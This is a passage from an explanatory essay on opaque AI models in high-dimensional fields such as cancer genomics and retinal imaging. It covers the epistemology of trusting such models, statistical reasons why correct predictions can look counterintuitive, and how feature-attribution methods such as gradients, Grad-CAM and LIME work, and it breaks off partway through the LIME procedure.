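# Black-box AI in high-dimensional domains: explaining, testing and acting on results that experts find counterintuitive

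## What a black-box model gives an expert

A black-box model is an AI model whose steps from input to output people cannot follow, because they are too complex or because the model's owner withholds them. AI now does a good deal of expert work. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) gives as examples diagnosing disease from X-ray and MRI images, sorting objects in telescope data, predicting protein shapes and proving theorems in geometry. Many such problems involve thousands of variables, and on some of them the models reach results that experts did not expect and whose derivation they cannot retrace.

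In a hypothetical case, an oncologist has a patient with a small, slow-growing breast tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes, so she expects surgery to be enough. A laboratory then measures the activity of 20,000 genes in the tumour, and a model turns the measurements into a single number, a 70% chance that the cancer will return within five years. Nobody in the clinic can explain how the model reached that estimate. The patient probably needs chemotherapy if the estimate is right, but the treatment would make the patient ill for no benefit if the oncologist is right.

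The gene measurements are high-dimensional data, meaning that each case has very many variables, often more than there are cases. A study that measures 20,000 genes in 500 patients has forty times as many variables as patients. A scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is also high-dimensional, since it contains a million numbers. The oncologist's score is a non-intuitive output, meaning a prediction, design or proof that conflicts with an expert's expectations or that the expert cannot connect to known reasons. The score meets both conditions, but an output needs to meet only one. For example, a chemist who receives a promising compound from a family that nobody had considered may have had no expectation for it to contradict.

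### Opacity, complexity, secrecy and training

Much of the later literature on opacity uses a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports that, under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. Opacity therefore depends on both the process and the person, and can change when either does, whereas complexity depends only on the process. A mathematician can work through a long, complex proof and decide which steps matter to the argument and which are trivial, but nobody can do that with the computation behind the relapse score.

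Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that deep-learning models (those built from many layers of simple numerical units) are already fully open in a mathematical sense, because anyone who has the file can read every number in it. But people lack a way to interpret those numbers in terms of genes and tumours, so they can't see how the parts contribute to the score. Humphreys thought the main problem was speed, and that a person could, in principle, examine every step if the computation were slowed down enough. Slowing it down would help less than it seems, because the person would still be unable to interpret the numbers.

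Secrecy and lack of training can also keep people from following a model. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the scale and character of machine learning. A company can publish its code and a doctor can take a course, but the model's scale may still make it hard to follow. The term "black-box model" covers models that are secret or too complex to follow, but not a five-variable formula that one doctor never learned to read, because a colleague can quickly explain it to her.

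### What arrives, and what it takes to check it

One patient's outcome cannot show that a risk score is wrong, because a 70% risk of relapse is consistent with either outcome. Checking the score requires following many patients with similar scores, which takes five years for this model.

Other models output a ranked list of candidates. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes BenevolentAI, a system that links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph. A team searched it for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and the leading candidate was baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The graph also showed some grounds for this result. Baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells and two others involved in immune signalling, whereas the rivals fedratinib, sunitinib and erlotinib inhibit only the first. A clinical trial can test the drug at the top of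 such a list, but it provides little evidence about the ranking, since few people run trials on the drugs further down.

A design, such as one for a protein or an antenna, is easier to check because someone can build it and measure whether it works, although the measurements cover only the conditions someone thought to test. A proof is easier still in one respect, because every step is written down and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through them in order. Its validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it. Duede argues more generally that when people can verify an output independently, the opacity of the model that produced it no longer matters to whether the output counts as knowledge.

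Written recommendations are the hardest to check as a whole because they mix several kinds of claim. A recommendation such as "Give this patient chemotherapy" rests on a prediction, an estimate of what the drugs would do, and a judgement about how much suffering a given gain in survival is worth. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. Outcome data can test the risk estimate but can't settle their disagreement about when to treat.

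### Three questions about one output

An expert who asks for an explanation may want to know whether the output is right, why the model produced it, or why it is true of the world.

A method can predict well, and be easy to follow, without explaining why the things it predicts happen. In *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?*, Vutha describes how people used Ptolemy's system of circles within circles to predict the motions of the planets rather well for more than a thousand years. Anyone who learned the method could see exactly how it produced its predictions, but it did not explain why planets move as they do. Newton later provided that explanation.

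Knowing why a model produced an output does not settle whether the output is right. Durán cites a well-known image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background, which has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf or a dog. The classifier correctly labels a wolf in snow as a wolf, but for the same reason it also labels a husky in snow as a wolf.

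Requests for explanation often treat the last two questions as one. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes an older demand that an expert system show why its actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain". That demand made sense when programmers had written the principles into the system. A model that fits patterns in data may contain no such principles. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, imagine a Newton who fails to find the law of gravity and instead trains a model on astronomical data. Inside the model, he might find numerical relationships that take hundreds of pages to print and that he could not use, even though the machine could use them to predict orbits.

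Even an explanation of the model itself can be incomplete. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers might locate a pattern of activity inside a language model, switch it on and off and measure the effect on behaviour, yet have no human concept for what it represents. Whether trained models contain many such patterns is an open empirical question.

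The oncologist most urgently needs to know whether the score is right. Knowing why the model produced it could help her catch a mistake, for instance if the model had responded to the way one laboratory handles its samples. If the score is right, an explanation of why it is true would be a discovery about breast cancer.

### Words for explanations and for trust

A local explanation covers one output. Durán's example comes from LIME, a program that fits a simple model around a single prediction. In it, a classifier labels a patient as having flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A global explanation, such as "the relapse score rises with the activity of genes that drive cell division", describes the model's behaviour across all cases. Much of the field uses feature attribution, which gives each input variable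 a number for its share in the output.

An explanation of either sort is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. "The classifier used the snow" is a faithful explanation of the answer "wolf". A picture that highlights the animal's muzzle would be plausible to a zoologist but would misdescribe that classifier. Durán and Jongsma raise this concern about heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. They argue that the viewer gets an appealing picture but, so far, no reason to believe that it represents the model's inner workings.

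A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the relapse model is calibrated, the cancer returns in about 70 of every 100 patients whom it scores at 70%. Because calibration is measured across a group, the model can still predict poorly for some recognisable kind of patient within it.

A user has calibrated trust when they rely on the AI more in cases where it is more likely to be right. For example, the oncologist follows the score for common tumours but discounts it for a rare type on which the model has done badly. The two failures are overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define "appropriate reliance" as cases where the person starts out wrong and follows correct advice, or starts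 out right and ignores incorrect advice. They also point out that measuring how well a person and an AI do together requires the true answers, so these measures summarise past performance and do not show a doctor whether to rely on the AI in the current case.

### Can anyone know something from an opaque instrument?

Suppose the relapse model has a long, good record. Philosophers disagree about whether the oncologist then knows, from the score alone, that her patient is at high risk. They disagreed about similar cases long before AI.

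The case that a black-box model can justify belief starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the main form of this view to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. A few years earlier, David Armstrong had compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a reliable thermometer. Eyesight and memory justify beliefs in people who know nothing about retinas or neurons, and physicians use MRI scanners that they could not fully explain. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and comparisons with data have found a high fraction to be very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies belief in the model's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

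Durán and Jongsma make what is probably the best argument on this side. Someone who distrusts an opaque model asks for a second program to explain how it works, but that program is usually opaque too, so trusting its explanations also needs a justification. A third program would raise the same problem. At some point people have to accept a process because it has proved reliable, and if reliability can justify trusting the second program, it is hard to see why it could never justify trusting the model.

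The classic reply is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. He is right, but BonJour holds that he is not justified. The story is less effective against the oncologist, because she has seen the test results and so has evidence that the model is reliable.

Duede's objection applies to her. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that a test record alone can justify them. Training often yields many models with equally good test scores that can behave very differently when used on new cases. Because the models are opaque, nobody can pick out the ones that will fail. Nor can anyone identify the relapse model's limits the way users of a mercury thermometer can identify its limits. They know that the thermometer works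 by the expansion of mercury, so they know it is useless below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.

A reliable model can also become unreliable when circumstances change. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer model that correctly treats a certain postcode as a sign of severe disease because a toxic factory stands there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still rates cancers from that postcode as severe, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. Philosophers call a related puzzle the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate. The relapse model might do well on breast cancer in general but badly on small tumours in women under forty, and it is unclear which success rate applies to a particular patient.

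Reliabilists about AI have partly conceded this point. In *Beyond transparency* Durán discusses a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUC of 0.954, meaning that it would rank a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal, because criminality depends on law and social circumstances to which the network had no connection. On his account, whether a model counts as reliable depends on several kinds of indicator, including technical performance, sound use of scientific knowledge, and testing and criticism by a research community. Both camps therefore agree that a test score alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether indicators external to the model can establish its reliability by themselves. Alvarado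 (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that an account of a device's reliability can leave out its internal features. Durán and Jongsma themselves call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" at one point, which Véliz and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument.

Rare disasters are the hardest cases for the reliabilist. Humphreys held that one egregious error can be enough to withdraw the label "reliable", however good the average. Durán answers that such errors occur when an indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its 1996 flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path, and a velocity value was too large for the space the program had reserved for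 it. Durán's diagnosis is convincing, but it depended on investigators being able to read the code. After a comparable failure in a black-box model, they might never find the missing check.

The reliabilist case is therefore strongest where people can check a model's outputs against the truth often, quickly and across the full range of cases it is used for. Biologists can do much of this checking for predicted protein structures. The oncologist has to wait five years to learn whether a score was right, and by then the hospital may be treating a different mix of patients with different drugs.

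## Why correct conclusions from many variables can look wrong

Until the five years have passed, the oncologist will probably judge the relapse score by whether it fits what she knows about breast cancer. She might ask which genes raised it, whether those genes make sense, and how similar patients fared. These are good checks on a conclusion drawn from five variables, but a correct conclusion drawn from thousands can fail all three, in large part for arithmetic reasons.

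### Many weak signals

Suppose that half of all patients relapse and that a laboratory measures 1,000 independent variables in each patient. Each variable follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients who relapse and those who don't, but its average is 0.1 standard deviations higher in those who relapse, so the two curves overlap almost completely. The best rule based on one variable is to predict relapse when its value is above the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is 0.05 standard deviations from each average, so the rule is right with probability Φ(0.05), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. This probability is about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

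Adding up all 1,000 values increases the gap between the two groups in proportion to the number of variables, to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only with the square root of that number, to √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The gap is 3.16 standard deviations, so each group's average lies 1.58 standard deviations from the midpoint, and the rule is right with probability Φ(1.58), or 94%. For p independent variables with a gap of δ each, the accuracy is Φ(δ√p / 2).

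An expert who went through one patient's variables would find little that seemed to justify such a good prediction, because on average 520 would point to the right answer and 480 to the wrong one. If she used only the ten variables she knew best, she would be right 56% of the time. With a hundred, she would be right 69% of the time.

This calculation assumes that someone already knows which way each variable points, but a real model has to learn that from data. With 250 training patients in each group, the estimate of each gap has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap, so about 130 of the 1,000 variables would get a weight with the wrong sign. A model that weighted each variable by its estimated gap would still be right about 88% of the time, even though anyone who inspected it would find many weights that really are wrong.

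The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that, within each group, every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a study of ordinary size. The variance of the sum rises from 1,000 to 1,000 × (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 10,990, because each variable shares a little variation with the 999 others. The standard deviation rises to about 105 while the gap stays at 100, so the accuracy falls from 94% to Φ(0.48), or 68%. Adding more variables would barely help. With a uniform correlation ρ, the gap can never exceed δ/√ρ standard deviations, which is 1 in this case, so the accuracy cannot exceed about 69% however many variables the laboratory adds.

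Many genes in breast tumours seem to be informative but to share much of their variation. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) found that, at a threshold that lets through about 10% false alarms, the activity of 1,234 out of 5,852 genes correlated with whether the cancer spread within five years. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) pooled eight datasets and trained classifiers on up to 500 patients, but the best still got about 35% of new patients wrong on average. One likely reason that combining so many genes doesn't give more accurate predictions is that many of them rise and fall together.

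### Effects that reverse

A variable can raise risk across all patients but lower it within every group of comparable patients. The table shows this with invented numbers for a gene, G, in 1,000 patients.

| Tumour type | G highly active | G less active |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 5 of 100 relapse (5%) | 40 of 400 relapse (10%) |
| Fast-growing | 160 of 400 relapse (40%) | 50 of 100 relapse (50%) |
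| All patients | 165 of 500 relapse (33%) | 90 of 500 relapse (18%) |

Overall, patients with an active G relapse almost twice as often as those with an inactive G. But G is mostly active in fast-growing tumours, which relapse more anyway, and among patients whose tumours grow at the same speed, those with an active G do better. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An oncologist who has treated many of these patients has learned the overall pattern. A model that also uses the growth rate will lower its risk estimate when G is active, and she may well take this for a mistake. But for a patient with a fast-growing tumour and an active G, 40% is the better estimate. Neither comparison shows what would happen if a drug switched G off, since G may only accompany whatever protects these patients.

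The same reversal can occur in linear models without any obvious subgroups. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from two variables, all standardized. If r₁ and r₂ are the variables' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, the first variable's weight is (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²). With r₁ = 0.2, r₂ = 0.5 and r₁₂ = 0.6, the weight is −0.16, even though the variable is positively correlated with the outcome. In a model with thousands of correlated genes, adding or dropping one can flip the sign of another's weight, so a sign that surprises an expert is weak evidence of an error.

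### Combinations with no single cause

In another invented case, genes A and B are each active in half of all patients, independently of each other, and the cancer returns exactly when only one of them is active. Someone who studies only A will find a relapse rate of 50% whether or not A is active, and the same goes for B. Yet the two genes together fully determine the outcome. If the oncologist asks which gene gave her patient a high score, there is no good answer, because neither gene helps predict relapse unless the other's state is known. The example extends to ten genes, where the outcome depends on whether an odd number of them are active, and knowing the states of any nine does not help predict it.

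Most real interactions do leave some trace in the single variables, but they are still hard for people to spot. Among 20,000 genes there are about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. A researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5% level would get around 10 million false alarms even if no pair mattered. With so many combinations, one that matters is likely to be one no specialist has heard of. For the same reason, a flexible model trained on 500 patients will also find many combinations that fit those patients by luck.

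### Why similar past cases stop being similar

Doctors often check a prediction about a patient against similar patients. Doing this with data requires a definition of "similar", usually a small distance between two patients' lists of measurements. If each patient has p independent measurements that each follow a standard bell curve, the squared distance between two patients is the sum of p squared differences. Each squared difference has an average of 2 and a variance of 8, so the sum has an average of 2p and a standard deviation of √(8p). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative spread of squared distances, √(2/p).

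With two measurements, the spread is as large as the average, so some patients are close and others far away. The spread falls to 14% of the average with 100 measurements, 4.5% with 1,000 and 1% with 20,000. With 20,000 measurements, the nearest of 500 past patients is only 1 or 2% closer than a typical one. The computer can still find a nearest neighbour, but the choice depends mostly on noise.

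In the weak-signal example, checking a prediction against similar past cases can mislead an expert. The squared distance between two patients averages 2,000 if they are from the same group and 2,010 if they are from different groups, with a standard deviation of about 89. A random patient from the same group is therefore closer than one from the other group only about 54% of the time. The sum can be right for 94% of patients even though the most similar past cases are close to an even mix of relapses and recoveries. An expert shown those cases would conclude that the model had no basis for its prediction.

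Distances are least informative when the measurements are independent. Genes that work together, or neighbouring pixels in a scan, vary along far fewer directions than there are variables, so distances between them stay more informative. Distances can also improve if they count only the features that matter to the outcome, but someone has to know or learn which ones those are.

### Equally good models built on different genes

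Often many models predict about equally well but use the variables differently. This is called the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An early example comes from breast cancer research. In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a set of 70 genes whose activity predicted whether a tumour would spread. Other teams published their own sets, but the lists hardly overlapped. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common.

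Different patients, laboratory chips and statistics could have explained the mismatch. To rule these out, Ein-Dor and colleagues used only the 2002 data and the 2002 method. They took 77 of the 96 patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and ranked 5,852 genes by correlation with the outcome. They then built classifiers from successive blocks of 70 genes (ranks 1 to 70, 71 to 140, and so on). Seven of the lower blocks predicted as well as the top one, including one that started at rank 701. When they repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the patients, more than 70% of the splits produced at least one lower block that matched the top one. However, each test group had only 19 patients, so a moderate difference in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

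The gene ranking was unstable. Two training groups that shared at least 58 of their 77 patients had fewer than half of their top 70 genes in common (33.7 on average). In a simulation of separately drawn groups, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. The leading genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the outcome, and chance moved each correlation by about 0.1. Because many genes were nearly tied, shifts of that size were enough to reorder the list.

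Classifiers based on different gene lists can still make the same predictions. Kim drew repeated samples from 1,372 patients and compared the resulting lists of 100 genes. The lists overlapped by 1.3% with 100 patients per sample and by 16.6% with 600. These results fit an earlier estimate by Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, which Kim reports as 2,000 to 3,000 patients for a 50% overlap. But classifiers trained on different samples of 300 patients gave the same prediction for about 95% of new patients. Some of this agreement must come from patients the samples shared. The classifiers also agreed with each other far more often than they were correct, so two laboratories that get the same score from different genes have not confirmed that the score is right.

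So many gene sets work that any set might. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested this on data from 295 patients in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They began with three gene sets with no evident link to cancer, from studies of laughter after a meal, mice that had lost fights, and where in the body skin cells come from. All three separated patients with better survival from those with worse survival. They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. About 60% of the published signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 of the 47 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

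Venet and colleagues traced most of the signatures' predictive value to cell division. Fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of 58% of the measured genes rose or fell with an index of division, so almost any large set of genes indirectly measures division. When they subtracted the index from the data, most of the predictive value disappeared. They compare this to finding that people live longer in countries with more televisions per household, since both rise with national wealth.

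*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature…*, a 2013 article defending one such signature, points out that the three unrelated sets separated patients only modestly (death rates in the worse group were 1.8 to 2.4 times those in the better one), that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction although a biological theory predicts only one, and that they tried these three sets on a single group of patients. The first two objections are fair, and they weaken the examples of the three unrelated sets. The third matters less to the main result, because Venet and colleagues repeated the wider comparison in a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best random ones.

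Later work suggests that cell division is only part of the explanation. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, examined 34 cancer datasets and found that random gene sets predicted survival more often than chance allows in 17 of them. Correcting for cell division removed the effect in only two of the 17. Shimoni suspects that hidden subtypes cause it. In a dataset of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, 7% of random 64-gene sets predicted survival, close to the 5% expected by chance. The figure was 80% in lower-grade brain tumours and 99% when the two diseases were pooled. Random gene sets can be used to distinguish the two diseases, which have very different survival, so they also predict survival in the pooled data. The figure was 21% in Shimoni's breast cancer data, so the strength of the effect varies considerably between datasets.

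Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*, went further by removing the genes in each of 48 signatures, then all genes involved in the same biological processes, and in one version the known cell-division genes too. Random sets of the remaining genes still predicted outcomes. *Severe testing with high-dimensional omics data* (2022) puts the number of such substitutes at around 10¹⁴³, and *Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* (2021) reports the same pattern for all 32 prostate cancer signatures it covers. Manjang and colleagues conclude that the signatures predict sensibly but have no value for revealing causes. This conclusion is somewhat too strong. They counted a random set as a substitute if its association with the outcome was statistically significant, so a substitute may be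 less accurate than the original signature. The substitutes also show only that prediction alone can't identify the genes that drive the disease, and a given signature may still contain some of those genes.

Whether the oncologist recognizes the genes on the list is therefore poor evidence of whether the score is accurate, since a model could have predicted about as well without the familiar genes.

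### Signals that people cannot see

Ophthalmologists can't tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks that learned to do so from images of 284,335 patients. Their AUC was 0.97 in two separate test groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients, where guessing would give 0.5.

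In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then trained a model that also did well, which they described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for this model, with accuracy falling to 78.6% on images from elsewhere. So the signal is real, although part of what the model learned seems to have been specific to its own data.

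Researchers have found it much harder to identify the cue than to show that one exists. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, while Korot and colleagues' results pointed to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* (2025), a study of patients with diabetic eye disease, the maps highlighted the central region in women and the disc and blood vessels in men. Both areas may therefore hold evidence, but these findings do not show what differs there.

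Another approach is to measure features that people can name. Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 such measurements and found, among other differences, that women's optic discs were more oval. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a model that judged sex from the measurements reached an AUC of 0.78. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, object that so many tests on the same images will produce some false positives. They used explanation tools only to suggest differences, shortlisted the suggestions on 100 new images and tested the shortlist on another 400. They found that in men the area around the disc was slightly darker and the network of vessels had more branches.

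These differences were only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. A difference of 0.3 gives 56% accuracy by itself. The five that Delavari and colleagues confirmed would together reach an AUC of about 0.65 if they were independent, but they are not, because four of them describe the same vessels. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take roughly 110 independent differences of 0.25 standard deviations. There may be one strong cue that nobody has found, or there may be only a large number of faint ones. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the responsible features as elusive.

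In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that models can predict patients' recorded race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. A model that picks up race without anyone noticing could treat groups of patients differently. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) included race among the eight prediction tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained an image generator to alter one visual attribute at a time, kept the attributes that most changed a classifier's answer, and showed before-and-after pictures to a panel of doctors and social scientists. Doctors alone might mistake a cue to recorded race for biology when it came from equipment, living conditions or access to care. Across the eight tasks, the method found known signs of disease, unknown but plausible differences between the retinas of men and women, and some cues with no medical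 basis. One classifier's predictions of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, varied with the patient's eye makeup.

### Why "problems" predicts a happy customer

Surprising associations also appear in small models that anyone can read. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained word-weighting models to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Reviewers seldom mention a car part's fit unless it is wrong, so "fit" counted towards a negative review. Medicine has similar cases, such as a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

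Qu and colleagues gave 300 people words of this kind and asked which sentiment each word predicted, when a reviewer might use it that way, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. One group had no help. The others saw full reviews containing the word, typical phrases containing it, a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained it, or the chart with either the reviews or the phrases. People without help did no better than guessing. The table shows where each aid improved results by a statistically significant amount compared with no aid.

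| Aid | Judged the sentiment correctly | Also accepted the word as strong evidence | Gave valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full reviews and chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typical phrases and chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the chart alone, people reached the right answer quickly, but they could not say why it was right and did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Phrases supplied the reason. Only phrases and the chart together improved all three measures, and no aid made people more confident. However, every word in this part of the study was good evidence, so "yes" was always the correct answer to the last question. An aid that made people accept any association would have scored well, so the study can't show whether phrases and charts help people reject a bad one.

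The study also suggests a way to anticipate such surprises. The team asked a language model, BART, to rate how positive each of 600 words sounded, and its ratings correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements. A developer could compare such ratings with the weights of the model being explained and prepare further explanation for words where the two do not match.

### Three sources of surprise

An AI result may surprise an expert because it reflects a real pattern that is unfamiliar to her. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the standard example, from the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn as children to make this type of move only on the third or fourth line. Some onlookers thought the operator had misplaced the stone,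 but AlphaGo won the game, and strong players now consider the move reasonable.

The model may also be wrong. It may have fitted chance patterns in too few cases, or relied on a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not for the reason that matters. Eye makeup is a likely shortcut for predicting haemoglobin, because removing makeup doesn't change a person's haemoglobin level. A shortcut and a discovery can look the same in a single surprising case, so telling them apart requires testing the model on new cases where the shortcut no longer works.

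A result may also be correct while its explanation is misleading. Poplin and colleagues' heat maps came from separate, smaller networks than the ones that reached an AUC of 0.97, so the maps could be accurate for the smaller networks but wrong for the larger ones. A true explanation can also mislead. For example, an oncologist might read "an active G lowers the risk" as a claim about all patients, when it is only about patients whose tumours grow equally fast.

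More than one of these can be present at once. The model with 500 training patients was right 88% of the time but had about 130 weights with the wrong sign, so its predictions were more trustworthy than any account of its individual variables. How plausible such an account sounds is a poor guide to whether it is faithful. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as though those words had determined the sentiment, and participants came up with reasons why they mattered.

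## How feature attribution is computed

Most explanations that accompany an AI prediction are feature attributions, usually shown as a bar chart with one bar per variable or a heat map over an image. A small invented model can show how the main methods differ. It takes three measurements, a, b and c, and outputs the score f = 2a + 3bc. A patient with a = b = c = 1 has a score of 5, and a patient with zero on all three has a score of 0. Of the first patient's 5 points, 2 clearly come from a. The other 3 are harder to divide between b and c, because neither adds anything when the other is zero.

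The baseline is the reference input with which a method compares the case, here the all-zero patient. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the output for the case minus the output for the baseline, a difference of 5 in this example. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort the methods by five choices: what it means for a variable to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to take from the baseline to the case, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through a network's layers. They argue that every method makes at least one of these choices, so no attribution is free of assumptions.

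### Gradients and heat maps

The gradient for variable i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other variables stay fixed. In the small model it is 2 for a, 3c for b and 3b for c, so the patient's gradients are 2, 3 and 3. They add up to 8 instead of 5 because the term that b and c share is counted in full for both.

A program can calculate the gradient of the score for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network. The simplest heat maps colour each pixel by the size of its gradient, so a slight change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot.

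A gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes around the case being explained. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. A gradient map would show x as nearly irrelevant there, although x accounts for the entire output. Gradients can understate a feature's importance in the same way when a classifier is already very confident.

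Gradient maps also tend to look alike whichever answer they are for. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals. Their own method works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last layer of detectors outputs a stack of grids called feature maps, often with 14 by 14 cells, and each grid records where one pattern appears. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

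1. Give each feature map k a weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. Here y is the score for the chosen answer, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activity of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is the average gradient over the map.
2. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero.
3. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image and lay it on top.

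Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their activities are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and is highlighted, while a cell where they are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and stays blank. So a blank area may contain evidence against the answer, which the method has discarded. The resulting map is also too coarse to show whether the network used a tiny lesion or the tissue next to it, because each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

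Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the object's true position. The box or the network's label was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. A map passes this test only if it highlights the object, so a map that accurately showed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow would fail.

### LIME's local fit

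LIME, the program behind the flu example, does not need access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random pieces switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
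3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight for its closeness to the original x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
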